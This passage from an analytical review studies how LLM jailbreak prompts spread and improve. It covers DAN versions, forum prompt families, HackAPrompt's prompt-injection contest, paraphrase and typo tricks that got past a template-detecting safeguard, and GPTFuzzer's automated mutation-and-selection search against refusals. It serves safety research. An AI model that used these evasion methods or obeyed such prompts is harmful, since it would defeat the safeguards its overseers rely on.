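Their comparison of successive DAN versions is more useful. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. With the two unrestricted fields again excluded, the success rate rises from 29 percent for DAN 5.0 to 100 percent for DAN 9.0. Unlike edit distance, the version numbers also indicate intended lineage, since whoever named a prompt DAN 9.0 presumably meant it as a successor to the earlier ones.

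Nearly all the improvement came between versions 5.0 and 7.0, which left little room for later versions to improve. Liu and colleagues attribute the older version's low score to OpenAI's efforts to block it. If they are right, DAN 7.0 may have been no better than DAN 5.0 was when it was new. To find out whether the prompt improved or DAN 5.0 became less effective, researchers would have to test DAN 5.0 on the model its author wrote it for.

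### Whether successful prompts spread further

About nine in ten of the families that Shen and colleagues found had fewer than nine members. These small families typically reached two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, compared with seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days for the large ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that users pass on and adapt a prompt once it has proved effective, and that other prompts soon vanish.

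The figures don't prove this, though it may well be true. A family with more prompts will almost automatically have more contributors and a longer history. Some families would also grow much larger than others even if people just copied whatever they happened to see.

A better test is whether prompts from large families succeed more often. The researchers took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two chosen at random. They tested each prompt on several models with 390 forbidden questions, asking each question five times, and used a language model to judge the answers. GPT-3.5 answered 41.0 percent of the questions without a jailbreak prompt, 68.5 percent with a prompt from a large family and 64.4 percent with 129 prompts from the other families.

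In large families, 27 percent of prompts had success rates above 95 percent, compared with 12 percent of other prompts. But the average success rate in large families was only four percentage points higher, a small advantage for families that spread so much further.

Later families were not always more effective either. Two of the most recent large ones, "Exception" and "Narrative", circulated only on the website FlowGPT. In one test, GPT-3.5 wrote political campaign emails when asked directly, but declined when the request came inside an Exception prompt, because the character it had to play was interested only in sex. Many users of the prompt may have wanted only erotic role-play, so the researchers' questions may have tested it on tasks those users did not need it for.

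Chat logs allow a more direct comparison of popularity and success. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations, and collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. Many of the jailbreak prompts in the logs were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The table lists the seven most prominent. The average number of uses per person is the total number of uses divided by the number of IP addresses, which stand in for people.

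| Prompt | Uses | People | Uses per person | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.8 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.3 |
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.8 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.9 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.4 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.8 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.2 |

DAN had the most users but the lowest success rate, while JailMommy had the fewest users and the highest success rate. Repeated use fits selection somewhat better, because the two least successful prompts were also the two least reused. Perhaps people first try whatever is famous and then go back to what works for them. Seven prompts are too few to be sure.

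The success rates are also skewed because Zhao and colleagues counted a success when either of two automatic tools flagged the answer as toxic. Such tools readily flag explicit sexual content, which several of these prompts were evidently written to produce. They can miss successful jailbreaks when the answer is polite, so DAN probably succeeded more often than the table suggests.

Most people who posted jailbreak prompts did little visible refining. Of the 803 accounts in the archive that Shen and colleagues built, 78.7 percent posted only one prompt, though some of these people may have edited someone else's. The people using 28 other accounts kept refining and sharing prompts for more than 100 days. They posted nine per account on average, or about 250 in total, which is somewhat less than a fifth of the archive. The most active user posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers within 250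 days, and soon adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. When one person improves a prompt this persistently, the result may owe more to experience than to selection by a crowd.

### The paraphrase test

Meanwhile, OpenAI was changing its models. Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The June version was hardly more resistant than the March one. On the November version, the average success rate of prompts from large families fell from 67.1 to 10.3 percent. The model still answered about 41 percent of the questions without any template, so a typical jailbreak prompt now made an answer less likely. GPT-3.5 even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum was inside one of the blocked templates, so the researchers suspected a new safeguard that detected the templates themselves.

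Prompts from the other families succeeded slightly more often, at 16.2 percent, and three of them still worked more than 80 percent of the time. OpenAI may have concentrated on the prompts it saw most often, in which case wide copying made a prompt fail sooner. Some Discord users, who seem to have expected this, asked others not to post prompts on public platforms, and the "Anarchy" family took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit.

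Shen and colleagues then tested whether small wording changes would get the prompts past the safeguard. They translated the prompts into Chinese and back, had GPT-3.5 reword them using two different instructions, or inserted random typos into 1, 5 or 10 percent of the words. The table gives the percentage success rates on the November version.

| Change to the prompts | Average prompt | Best prompt |
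|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 47.7 |
| Translation and back | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| Rewording, first instruction | 37.6 | 68.7 |
| Rewording, second instruction | 35.9 | 71.4 |
| Typos in 1 percent of words | 26.9 | 51.7 |
| Typos in 5 percent of words | 38.8 | 77.8 |
| Typos in 10 percent of words | 27.9 | 85.7 |

The safeguard apparently depended on exact wording, which even random errors could disguise. A prompt could contain a fair number of errors and still work, so an altered copy can inherit its parent's ability to get answers.

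Changing the words made a few prompts very effective again, but on average the prompts still did worse than no template. The average rose when up to 5 percent of the words had typos, then fell again at 10 percent. At its highest it was 38.8 percent, compared with the 41.6 percent that the model answered without a template.

Shen and colleagues also counted how many altered copies they had to try before one beat the original. The average was fewer than ten, and about two to three for the most effective prompts. Trying random changes until one scores better is a small-scale version of what GPTFuzzer does.

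Prompts from online communities did much worse on newer models. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 attacks shared online between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Those from Discord, Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub all had success rates below 3 percent. The tests differ too much to measure how far safeguards improved after 2023, but they suggest that copying a prompt from a forum had become a poor way to jailbreak a commercial model.

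### Two million conversations

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) dispute the arms race between users and companies that growing prompts and successive DAN versions suggest. They assembled 2.2 million conversations from six datasets, including WildChat, a similar collection called LMSYS, and logs from hacking contests. In a sample of 103,981, they compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on about a dozen measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how much the text could be compressed.

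The researchers expressed each difference as Cliff's delta. Across all possible pairs of texts from the two groups, this is the share in which the first group's text scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower. Zero means no overall difference. Only three of the 36 comparisons were further from zero than 0.15, the researchers' limit for a negligible effect. The largest was 0.20, for length. Ignoring ties, the user's message in a successful jailbreak was longer than an ordinary one in about 60 percent of pairs.

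In WildChat, the only dataset that allowed a comparison over a long period, the complexity of users' messages stayed about the same. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity not much above normal conversation, perhaps because human ingenuity is limited.

The results depend heavily on how the researchers defined a jailbreak. They used automatic tools to score the toxicity of each side of a conversation from 0 to 1. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's side and the chatbot's side scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's side did. All other conversations counted as normal. The researchers ignored the user's intention because they considered it too hard to determine in logs of this size. Their rule is easy to apply consistently to millions of conversations, but it can misclassify them in two ways.

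Toxicity detection tools miss jailbreak prompts that use inoffensive language. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled real messages to the chatbot Vicuna by hand and checked which of the jailbreak attempts standard tools would flag. OpenAI's tool caught 10.5 percent and Google's Perspective 1.2 percent. A model trained on the Jigsaw collection of online comments caught 4.7 percent, and the main tool that Creo and colleagues used was trained on the same kind of data. The test included fewer than a hundred jailbreak attempts, but rates this low leave little doubt that such tools miss many of them.

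Judging the chatbot's answers has the same weakness. Shen and colleagues ran Perspective on the answers to their prompts, again with a cut-off of 0.5, and it rated only 0.01 percent of the answers to Basic prompts as toxic. By that standard, the Basic prompts, which are the original DAN family, would almost never have succeeded.

The rule also counts conversations in which nobody tried to get around the model's restrictions. A crude request that gets a crude answer counts as a successful jailbreak, even if the model never refused. In WildChat, sexual content accounted for 88.5 percent of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged. If many of the supposed jailbreaks were ordinary chats about sex, that could explain why they were about as complex as other ordinary chats.

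Mistakes of this second kind probably did more to hide a difference. A few thousand unnoticed jailbreaks would hardly change the average of two million normal conversations, but the jailbreak group had only about 110,000 members, so the same number of normal conversations wrongly included there would change its average more. Follow-up questions may have diluted the difference further, because Creo and colleagues measured each of a user's messages separately, and someone who pastes in a long template may then write short, simple questions.

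Complexity is also a poor measure of effectiveness. A short prompt can combine three techniques, and a long one may just repeat itself. Shen and colleagues found only a weak correlation of 0.16 between a prompt's length and its success rate, which could easily be due to chance. Prompts could therefore have become more effective while their complexity stayed stable, and the greater length of the Advanced family doesn't prove that its prompts improved.

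Creo and colleagues found one clear change over time: the toxicity of the chatbot's answers fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. They take this as a sign of better safety mechanisms, and Zhao and colleagues mainly credit an OpenAI update on June 27. Yet jailbreak prompts from large families had a success rate of 67.1 percent on the June version of GPT-3.5, compared with 68.5 percent on the March version. The model may have become less toxic without becoming much harder to jailbreak.

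The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that jailbreaks were longer than ordinary prompts, though the difference was much larger in the archive, where the average jailbreak prompt was one and a half times as long. They disagree mainly about whether jailbreaks changed over time. Shen and colleagues found that newly posted jailbreak prompts grew longer during 2023, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released updates, whereas Creo and colleagues found no such trend in what people sent.

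Both can be right, because an archive records each posted prompt regardless of how many people use it, while a log records every use. A few persistent authors can keep writing longer templates while most people go on pasting old ones. WildChat offers some support for this, since DAN, the oldest of the well-known prompts, still had the most users in its logs, which run until May 2024.

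## Interviews, user studies and contests

An archive can show that two prompts are similar, but not whether the second author had seen the first prompt, what they wanted from it or how many versions they threw away. Researchers have tried to find out by interviewing people, recording them at work and running contests.

### Borrowing among early jailbreakers

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers started with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Interviews lasted just under an hour on average, and the researchers asked people to share their screen and demonstrate an attack.

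From the transcripts, Inie and colleagues drew up a list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques in five categories:

- Language strategies use code, encodings, a particular writing style or commands to ignore earlier instructions.
- Rhetorical strategies persuade or distract the model, or ask for slightly more each time.
- Possible-worlds strategies invent a setting with different rules.
- Fictionalizing strategies include role-play and a change of genre, for instance to poetry.
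- Stratagems exploit how chatbots work, for example by regenerating an answer until a better one appears.

DAN is one of the 35 techniques, although a DAN prompt itself contains several. People who share a template can treat it as a single tool, even if it combines multiple techniques.

Interviews give direct evidence that people copy each other's prompts and change them. In the study by Inie and colleagues, many interviewees (defined as 7 to 13 people) said they found inspiration in other people's prompts. One described a core of perhaps a dozen people on Twitter who adopted and varied each other's ideas, and compared it to improvised theatre. Another had collected examples in a blog post and insisted that most were other people's work. Even professional testers took ideas from Twitter.

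The interviewees' changes to their prompts were partly blind and partly deliberate. One interviewee could spend an hour or two trying variations in "a trance state of trial and error". Another compared the techniques to a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents. A third looked for problems in the model's answer and worked backwards to the wording that might have caused each one.

Selection was much less organised. Most interviewees had no system for recording prompts or results, and the group had no shared measures of success. They stopped when an answer seemed good enough for their purpose. Some wanted attention, which doesn't require a jailbreak. One person's request for a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales* reached about 100,000 people.

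Prompts also went out of date quickly. Inie and colleagues observe that specific techniques tended to stop working sooner than the broader strategies behind them, so a lineage of jailbreaks may keep its strategy after its original wording stops working.

### Ninety-two people and one request

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, recorded 92 people trying to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. (The first author is not the Yu of GPTFuzzer.) The researchers classed the half who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10 as novices, and the other half as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write prompts. Participants could try as often as they liked but saw no example prompts and could not talk to one another.

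Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, and 21 made small changes such as telling the model to override its restrictions. None of these attempts worked. Most experts skipped this stage. Of the 46 experts, 41 started by imitating existing jailbreak prompts, often reusing familiar excuses or character names such as DAN.

Novices also came up with role-play and innocent-sounding excuses by themselves, and their versions were more varied than the experts' imitations. Some claimed the fake story would protect someone, a pattern the researchers had not found in 448 jailbreak prompts from online sources. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer. If the novices invented these approaches, two prompts can share a technique without sharing an ancestor. Some novices may have seen jailbreaks before, though, since all had used ChatGPT.

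Human raters scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response. Experts scored 2 or 3 more often than novices, some of whom got only refusals. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to participants' best scores. Many participants eventually succeeded, but the sessions produced at least 766 failed prompts, or more than eight per person.

Yu and colleagues then gave those 766 prompts to a program that repeatedly rewrote them to discourage refusals, disguise sensitive content and demand more detail. Another language model rated the answers. Within 100 rounds, 729 of the prompts had produced a fake news story. The 37 that never worked were short, mostly direct requests. A failed prompt can therefore still be a useful parent, but a person may well discard it after a refusal.

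The same researchers also tested altered versions of AIM, the role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat, on requests for misinformation. Renaming the AI character made little difference. Removing the emphasis on its immorality, or the statements that it never refuses, cut the success rate by almost half. This helps explain the renamed copies of AIM in the archive that Shen and colleagues built. A new name is close to what biologists call a neutral mutation, a change that hardly affects fitness.

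### HackAPrompt

Researchers have run contests to get larger samples. In *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) describe one they ran in May and June 2023. More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote more than 600,000 prompts. Participants attacked GPT-3, ChatGPT and Google's Flan-T5-XXL, each instructed to do an ordinary task such as translation.

In each of the contest's ten challenges, entrants had to make the model print exactly "I have been PWNED" or reveal a hidden key. This kind of prompt injection does not require the model to say anything harmful, so the contest is better evidence of how people search for prompts than of which techniques defeat safety training.

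A successful prompt earned points according to this formula:

points = difficulty × (10,000 − length in tokens)

Difficulty ranged from 1 to 10, and success on ChatGPT counted double. For example, a 500-token prompt that beat a challenge of difficulty 3 on ChatGPT earned 2 × 3 × 9,500 = 57,000 points. A public leaderboard showed live scores, and the prizes were worth $37,500 in total.

Entrants could test prompts on a practice page before submitting them. Of the 560,161 practice prompts, 7.7 percent worked, compared with 83.2 percent of the 41,596 submitted ones. Most of this gap probably arose because entrants submitted prompts that had already worked, so it is evidence of selection but not of improvement.

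Schulhoff and colleagues report that nearly all the attacks were compound, but they count any prompt with two or more instructions as compound, such as one that tells the model to print the sentence and leave out the full stop. The three leading teams' reports contain better evidence of reuse and recombination.

The winning team spent most of its effort on the ninth challenge, which put a backslash before every character of the input. After writing dozens of scripts in Chinese, the team combined its most efficient one with parts of others to make a prompt of more than 4,000 tokens. This prompt worked because its length left the model almost no room to add anything after the required sentence. The team then found another approach that needed about 950 tokens, and cut it to 500 by hand and then to 227 with a program.

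The runners-up took an idea from a competitor without seeing its prompt. The leaderboard showed that another team had solved the ninth challenge in 4,042 tokens, and one member of the runners-up realised that only the length trick could explain that number. Within a few hours, the runners-up had a 4,043-token solution, which they soon cut to 4,041.

They also tried each prompt in their collection on challenges it was not written for. This "prompts recycling" produced record-short solutions to two challenges and a hint for a third.

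The third team's routine came closest to textbook evolutionary search. Once the required sentence appeared somewhere in the output, the team made small changes to the prompt to see whether it kept working. If it did not, they started again with another prompt. They were in effect testing whether offspring would inherit the parent's success before developing it further. For a couple of challenges, they used a program to add and delete single characters.

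### What a leaderboard changes

Unlike forums, HackAPrompt gave everyone the same tasks, choice of models and judge, so an entrant could tell at once whether a change had helped. The scores were less dependable outside the contest. Many prompts that had beaten ChatGPT failed when the organisers reran them on a later version of the model.

A common score also directs the search towards whatever it rewards. Entrants had solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days (nobody solved the tenth), so much of the remaining competition was over shortening prompts. Under the scoring formula, cutting a solution from 4,041 tokens to 227 raises its points by 64 percent. Prompt lengths rose in spikes during the contest, probably as teams discovered the length trick, and fell near the deadline. On the forums, where length carried no penalty, newly posted jailbreak prompts grew longer during the same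 year.

The prizes gave teams a reason to keep their prompts to themselves. An evolutionary algorithm needs both prompts and their scores. Forum users share prompts but have no common way to score them, and the contest leaderboard showed only scores. During the contest, both were available mainly within teams, where members could see each other's prompts and scores.

Later contests have kept the leaderboard but use targets that are harder to judge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one on the platform Gray Swan Arena, with cash prizes and live rankings. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people on the same platform held 271,588 chats with AI agents. They saw each response before deciding whether to submit the attack to a judge. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and 8,648 of those (about 13 percent) succeeded. Success was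 presumably harder to recognise than in HackAPrompt, where entrants only had to look for one sentence.

### Techniques and pairs in a student contest

Neither kind of contest directly shows whether stacking helps. To find out, researchers need to label the techniques in each attempt, including the failures. *Guarding the Guardrails* did this for attacks by 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome on Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model, in two-hour sessions. Their nine tasks included eliciting biased statements and a secret word. The researchers labelled 1,364 conversations by hand, most of them with several techniques, and counted 185 successes.

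The table compares some of the results. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates compatible with the count if the conversations were independent.

| Techniques in the conversation | Successes | Rate (percent) | Interval (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 110 | 6 | 3–13 |
| Gradual escalation alone | 12 of 36 | 33 | 20–50 |
| Trigger phrases alone | 12 of 41 | 29 | 18–44 |
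| Prescribed opening and competing aims | 6 of 20 | 30 | 15–52 |
| DAN prompt | 7 of 22 | 32 | 16–53 |
| All conversations | 185 of 1,364 | 14 | 12–16 |

The most successful pair of techniques combined a prescribed opening for the answer with a request that included both a legitimate aim and a forbidden one. It did no better than gradual escalation or trigger phrases alone, and the intervals are so wide that any of the four could be the best.

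The pair's success was also partly luck, because the researchers chose the pair as the best of many. Their taxonomy has 31 main techniques, which allow 465 possible pairs. A pair with only the overall success rate of 14 percent would still have about a 1 in 22 chance of succeeding at least 6 times in 20. With dozens of pairs to choose from, a few would probably look this good by chance.

The results for the prescribed opening show no sign that the second technique helped. Across all combinations, 19 conversations with a prescribed opening succeeded, a rate of 31.1 percent, which implies a total of about 61. Excluding the 20 that used the best pair, 13 of about 41 succeeded, or 32 percent.

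Successful conversations did not mix more kinds of technique either. Among conversations that used at least one technique, the totals for the taxonomy's families imply that successful ones used about 1.8 families on average and failed ones about 1.9. The comparison is rough because two techniques from the same family count as one, and students may have combined more techniques on harder tasks.

Task difficulty could distort all these comparisons. One task, breaking an arbitrary rule, had a success rate of 48 percent, so any technique students used on it would look effective. The conversations also weren't fully independent, because some were branches of the same exchange and the same students wrote many of them.

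In a larger comparison, Yu and colleagues found a small advantage for combining strategies. They tested their 448 online prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2. Prompts that combined strategies avoided a refusal 29 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 27 percent for the single-strategy groups. But different people had written the prompts in each group, so the combined-strategy prompts may also have been better in other ways.

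### Self-selection, memory and artificial goals

Inie and colleagues interviewed people who were already prominent and willing to talk, nearly all of them men. Most said they jailbroke models for fun, and none said they wanted to cause harm. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a broader survey, found more varied motives. About 13 percent of respondents had jailbroken a chatbot for entertainment, 14 percent to explore its limits and 13 percent to get specific information, with some overlap. Someone who only wants an answer has little reason to keep improving a prompt or to share it, so the interviews may make remixing seem more common than it is.

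Interviewees may also have forgotten where an idea came from, and few had records to check. The HackAPrompt reports are retrospective too, and only the most successful teams wrote them, so they leave out teams that combined prompts just as diligently without success.

The user study recorded everything, so it did not rely on the experts' recall of what they had done. But its rules against examples and communication kept them from copying others during the session, so they could imitate only what they remembered or could find for themselves.

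In the contests, the organisers chose the goals. Inie and colleagues ask whether HackAPrompt's fixed target sentence influenced the entrants' strategies, and the teams' reports suggest that it did. The winners had many prompts that produced the sentence with an added full stop, which made the output invalid, and they put much of their ingenuity into removing the full stop.

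## GPTFuzzer: mutation and selection from human-written templates

Unlike a crowd of forum users, a program can test every prompt on the same model with the same judge and keep a complete record. Researchers can also switch off one part of the program and run the search again. Yu and colleagues did this with GPTFuzzer in 2023. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a revised version published at the peer-reviewed conference USENIX Security, used new questions and repeated each test five times.

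### One round of the search

GPTFuzzer keeps a pool of templates and repeats six steps:

1. The program chooses a template from the pool.
2. A language model alters the template.
3. The program inserts a forbidden question into the slot.
4. It sends the finished prompt to the target model.
5. A judge, which is another language model, decides whether the response counts as an answer.
6. If it does, the new template joins the pool. If not, the program discards it.

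The search ends when the program has used up its allowance of queries or reached its goal.

The pool starts with 77 human-written templates from the Jailbreak Chat prompts that Liu and colleagues collected. Some originally needed two messages, one to set up the scene and one to ask the question. Yu and colleagues condensed each of these into a single message so that each trial would take one query.

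The researchers wanted to know whether training a model against a template permanently blocks attacks based on it. One of their templates worked on the March 2023 version of ChatGPT but failed on the June version. When they added a passage at the beginning, it worked on both.

The June version also resisted most of the other templates better. On average, 51.6 of the 77 templates got an answer to a given question from the March version, and only 22.4 did from the June version. (Shen and colleagues, who used other prompts, questions and judges, found hardly any difference between the two versions.)

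### Five ways to alter a template

Yu and colleagues modelled GPTFuzzer on the software fuzzer AFL, but they expected that AFL's random changes would turn a template into nonsense, so they had ChatGPT rewrite the templates instead. They used a setting that makes its output vary, which means that the same template and instruction can produce many different results. There are five instructions, called mutation operators:

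- Generate produces a template in the same style with a different story or scenario.
- Crossover blends two templates into one.
- Expand adds new text at the beginning.
- Shorten condenses long sentences.
- Rephrase rewords every sentence while trying to keep the meaning.

One published example of crossover combines a Developer Mode prompt with a prompt that casts the model as an electronic travel guide. The offspring inherits the guide's character and Developer Mode's two-answer format, so it stacks a technique from each parent. The generate operator did less well in one example, where it turned the same Developer Mode prompt into a "Translator Mode" that still asks for two answers but is mostly about translation.

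ChatGPT did not always follow the instructions closely. The researchers rated samples of its output from 0 to 3, and the averages ranged from 1.63 for crossover to 2.73 for shorten. They had also wanted an operator that inserts text in the middle of a template, but ChatGPT scored only 0.23 on that. GPT-4 scored 1.96 but took almost three times as long over the whole set of tasks. The researchers therefore had expand add text only at the beginning.

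These mutations fall between AFL's random changes and the deliberate edits of forum users. ChatGPT writes coherent text, and its training data presumably included enough fiction and instructions for it to vary a scenario sensibly. But it receives only the template, not the target model's refusal, so it cannot identify what failed and fix that part.

### A judge trained on 7,700 answers

Yu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. In a full refusal, the model declines. In a partial refusal, it plays the character but withholds the forbidden content. In partial compliance, it provides the content with a warning, and in full compliance, without one. Both kinds of compliance count as success.

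To build a judge, the researchers put 100 questions into each of the 77 templates and labelled ChatGPT's 7,700 answers by hand. They trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on 80 percent of the answers and tested it on the rest, which came from different questions. It agreed with the human labels 96.2 percent of the time.

GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 92.0 percent of the time, but took 87 minutes to judge the 1,540 test answers, compared with 37 seconds for RoBERTa. A rule that looks for typical refusal phrases reached 71.0 percent, and OpenAI's moderation tool 67.6 percent. The published error rates imply that about 65 percent of the test answers were refusals, so a judge that called every answer a refusal would have scored not far below either method.

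RoBERTa's 96.2 percent accuracy was measured on ChatGPT's answers to human-written templates. The main experiments used it on a different model's answers to machine-written templates, where its accuracy may have differed. RoBERTa also did not check whether the answers were correct or useful, so the success rates below do not account for the jailbreak tax.

### Choosing the next parent

The templates in the pool differ greatly in quality. A program that always chooses the one with the best record may never discover that a rarely tried template is better, while one that chooses at random spends many queries on poor templates. A gambler faces the same problem with a row of slot machines whose payouts are unknown. One standard solution, the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives every template a score:

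score = r + c·√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r is the template's average reward, N is the number of rounds so far, and n is the number of times the program has chosen this template. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which is larger for templates the program has tried less often. The template with the highest score becomes the next parent.

Suppose the program has completed 100 rounds and c is 0.5. One template has an average reward of 0.30 from 60 trials, and another has 0.10 from 4 trials:

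- First template: 0.30 + 0.5 × √(9.21 / 61) = 0.49
- Second template: 0.10 + 0.5 × √(9.21 / 5) = 0.78

The program chooses the second template, despite its worse record, because four trials provide little information about it. If the template's reward stays at 0.10, its score falls below the first template's after ten more trials, and the program switches back.

A template's score in GPTFuzzer depends on how well its altered copies do, which is close to how biologists think of fitness. When the program tests a single question, a copy scores 1 if the model answers and 0 if it refuses. When it tests many questions, the copy's score is the fraction that the model answers.

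UCB has a weakness that animal breeders would recognise. If one template does well early, the program keeps returning to it, and soon most of the pool descends from it. Yu and colleagues therefore developed a method called MCTS-Explore, based on Monte Carlo tree search. It arranges the templates in a family tree, with the 77 originals at the top and each new template below its parent. (The tree has room for only one parent, so a product of crossover hangs below one of the two.)

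In ordinary tree search, the program starts at the top and moves down one generation at a time, taking the branch with the highest UCB score, until it reaches a template without offspring. That template becomes the next parent, and the program passes the reward from its mutated copy to every template along the path. As a result, a template with offspring in the pool can never be a parent again, and a successful line of descent gets more and more trials.

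MCTS-Explore makes two changes:

- At each level, the program has a certain probability, 10 percent in LLM-Fuzzer, of stopping early and using the template it has reached. This gives older templates further chances to reproduce.
- The program reduces the reward for long lines of descent. It subtracts 0.1 for each point on the path, including the top of the tree, but never lets a successful copy earn less than 0.2.

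Suppose a new template gets answers to 80 of 100 questions, for a raw reward of 0.8. If its parent is one of the human-written originals, the path has two points and the reward is 0.6. If its parent is four generations below an original, the path has six points and the reward is 0.2. A template with a long line of descent must therefore perform much better than one with a short line to earn the same reward. In LLM-Fuzzer, Yu and colleagues varied these settings within a reasonable range and found that the results changed little.

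The family tree also came from software testing. *AlphaFuzz* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) used Monte Carlo tree search to choose inputs for a fuzzer. *Alphuzz* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues) called the structure a "seed mutation tree" and argued that the relationships among inputs help a fuzzer decide which to use next.

### Results on Llama 2

Yu and colleagues first tested the 77 human-written templates without any search. On ChatGPT and the small open model Vicuna-7B, the best template got answers to 99 of 100 questions, which left almost no room for improvement. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, was much more resistant. The best template got answers to 20 of the questions, 47 templates got none, and no template worked for 46 of the questions.

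The researchers then ran two tests on Llama 2 with different sets of starting templates. In the first, GPTFuzzer worked on one of the 46 resistant questions at a time and could send up to 500 prompts for each. In the second, it tried every new template on all 100 questions. It had 50,000 queries in total, enough for 500 new templates. The last two columns of the table show the results of this second test. "Best five" is the share of questions that Llama 2 answered with at least one of the five best templates.

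| Starting templates | Resistant questions answered | Average queries | Best template (percent) | Best five (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals, no search | 0 of 46 | – | 20 | 47 |
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60 | 87 |
| The 30 with any success | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47 | 90 |
| The five most successful | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57 | 96 |
| The 47 without success | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53 | 93 |

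Llama 2 is long obsolete, so these success rates are history. The differences between the rows are still informative about how the search works.

In the test on single questions, evolution could not go beyond one generation. GPTFuzzer discarded every failure and stopped at the first success, so no template it wrote could become a parent. Every successful template was therefore an altered copy of a human-written one or a blend of two. With all 77 human-written templates in the pool, the average of 178 queries allowed about two altered copies of each.

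However, the same test is good evidence for inheritance. The five most successful templates ranked highest because of their results on the other 54 questions, since no template worked on these 46. About one in 22 of their altered copies got an answer to a resistant question, compared with less than one in 700 for the 47 templates without any success. Successful templates therefore had offspring that succeeded more often, even on questions where the parents had failed, which is the resemblance between parents and offspring that Lewontin's principles require.

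The 47 failed templates still led to answers for 21 of the 46 questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that these templates contained sound techniques but were too weak by themselves, or that Meta had trained the model against them specifically. Similarly, in the user study of fake news prompts, a program could turn most of the participants' failed prompts into working ones.

The starting templates mattered much less in the second test, where successful templates could become parents and the search could run for many generations. Starting from the 47 failures, the search produced a template that got answers to 53 percent of the questions, compared with 60 percent when it started from the full set of 77. These are apparently single runs, so small differences mean little.

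Yu and colleagues repeated this test on ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, again starting only with templates that had failed on the model being tested. ChatGPT had three such templates, and the search turned them into one that worked on all 100 questions. Vicuna-7B had just one, and the best result was only about 40 percent, although Vicuna was the least resistant of the three models. A single starting template may have provided too little variety, or it may have been a poor one.

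The comparison with the human originals somewhat favors GPTFuzzer, because the program had 500 new templates to choose from instead of 77 and chose the best ones using the same questions that had guided the search. A further test avoided the second problem. GPTFuzzer searched on three models at once, and the researchers then tried the five best templates on 100 new questions. Together, these templates got ChatGPT to answer all of them, the largest Llama 2 model to answer about 80 percent, and GPT-4, which was not used in the search, to answer more than 60 percent.

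LLM-Fuzzer used harder questions. Yu and colleagues chose 100 that had gone unanswered with all 77 templates. When the program worked on one question at a time, it succeeded on an average of 90 with Llama 2 and 97 with a newer version of GPT-3.5. Each successful template cost about six cents for Llama 2 and five cents for GPT-3.5. In the longer search on Llama 2, the best template had a success rate of 57.8 percent and the best five reached 85.0 percent, very close to the original results.

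### How much selection contributes

GPTFuzzer selects templates at two points. The first is admission to the pool, which is easy in the longer search because a template has to elicit an answer to only one of the 100 questions. The judge could even admit useless templates by mistake. It misclassified 2.7 percent of ChatGPT's refusals as successes, and at that rate almost any template would get in. Its error rate on Llama 2 must have been lower, since 47 of the original templates scored zero there.

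The researchers also varied how the program chose parent templates, and left the rest of it unchanged. The table shows the results on Llama 2 in percent. The original human-written templates score zero in 2024 because of how the researchers chose the questions.

| Choice of parents | Best template, 2023 | Best five, 2023 | Best template, 2024 | Best five, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals, no search | 20 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
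| Each in turn | 29 | 59 | 29 | 57 |
| Random | 37 | 55 | 34 | 56 |
| Ordinary tree search | – | – | 50 | 78 |
| UCB | 55 | 81 | 54 | 82 |
| MCTS-Explore | 60 | 87 | 58 | 85 |

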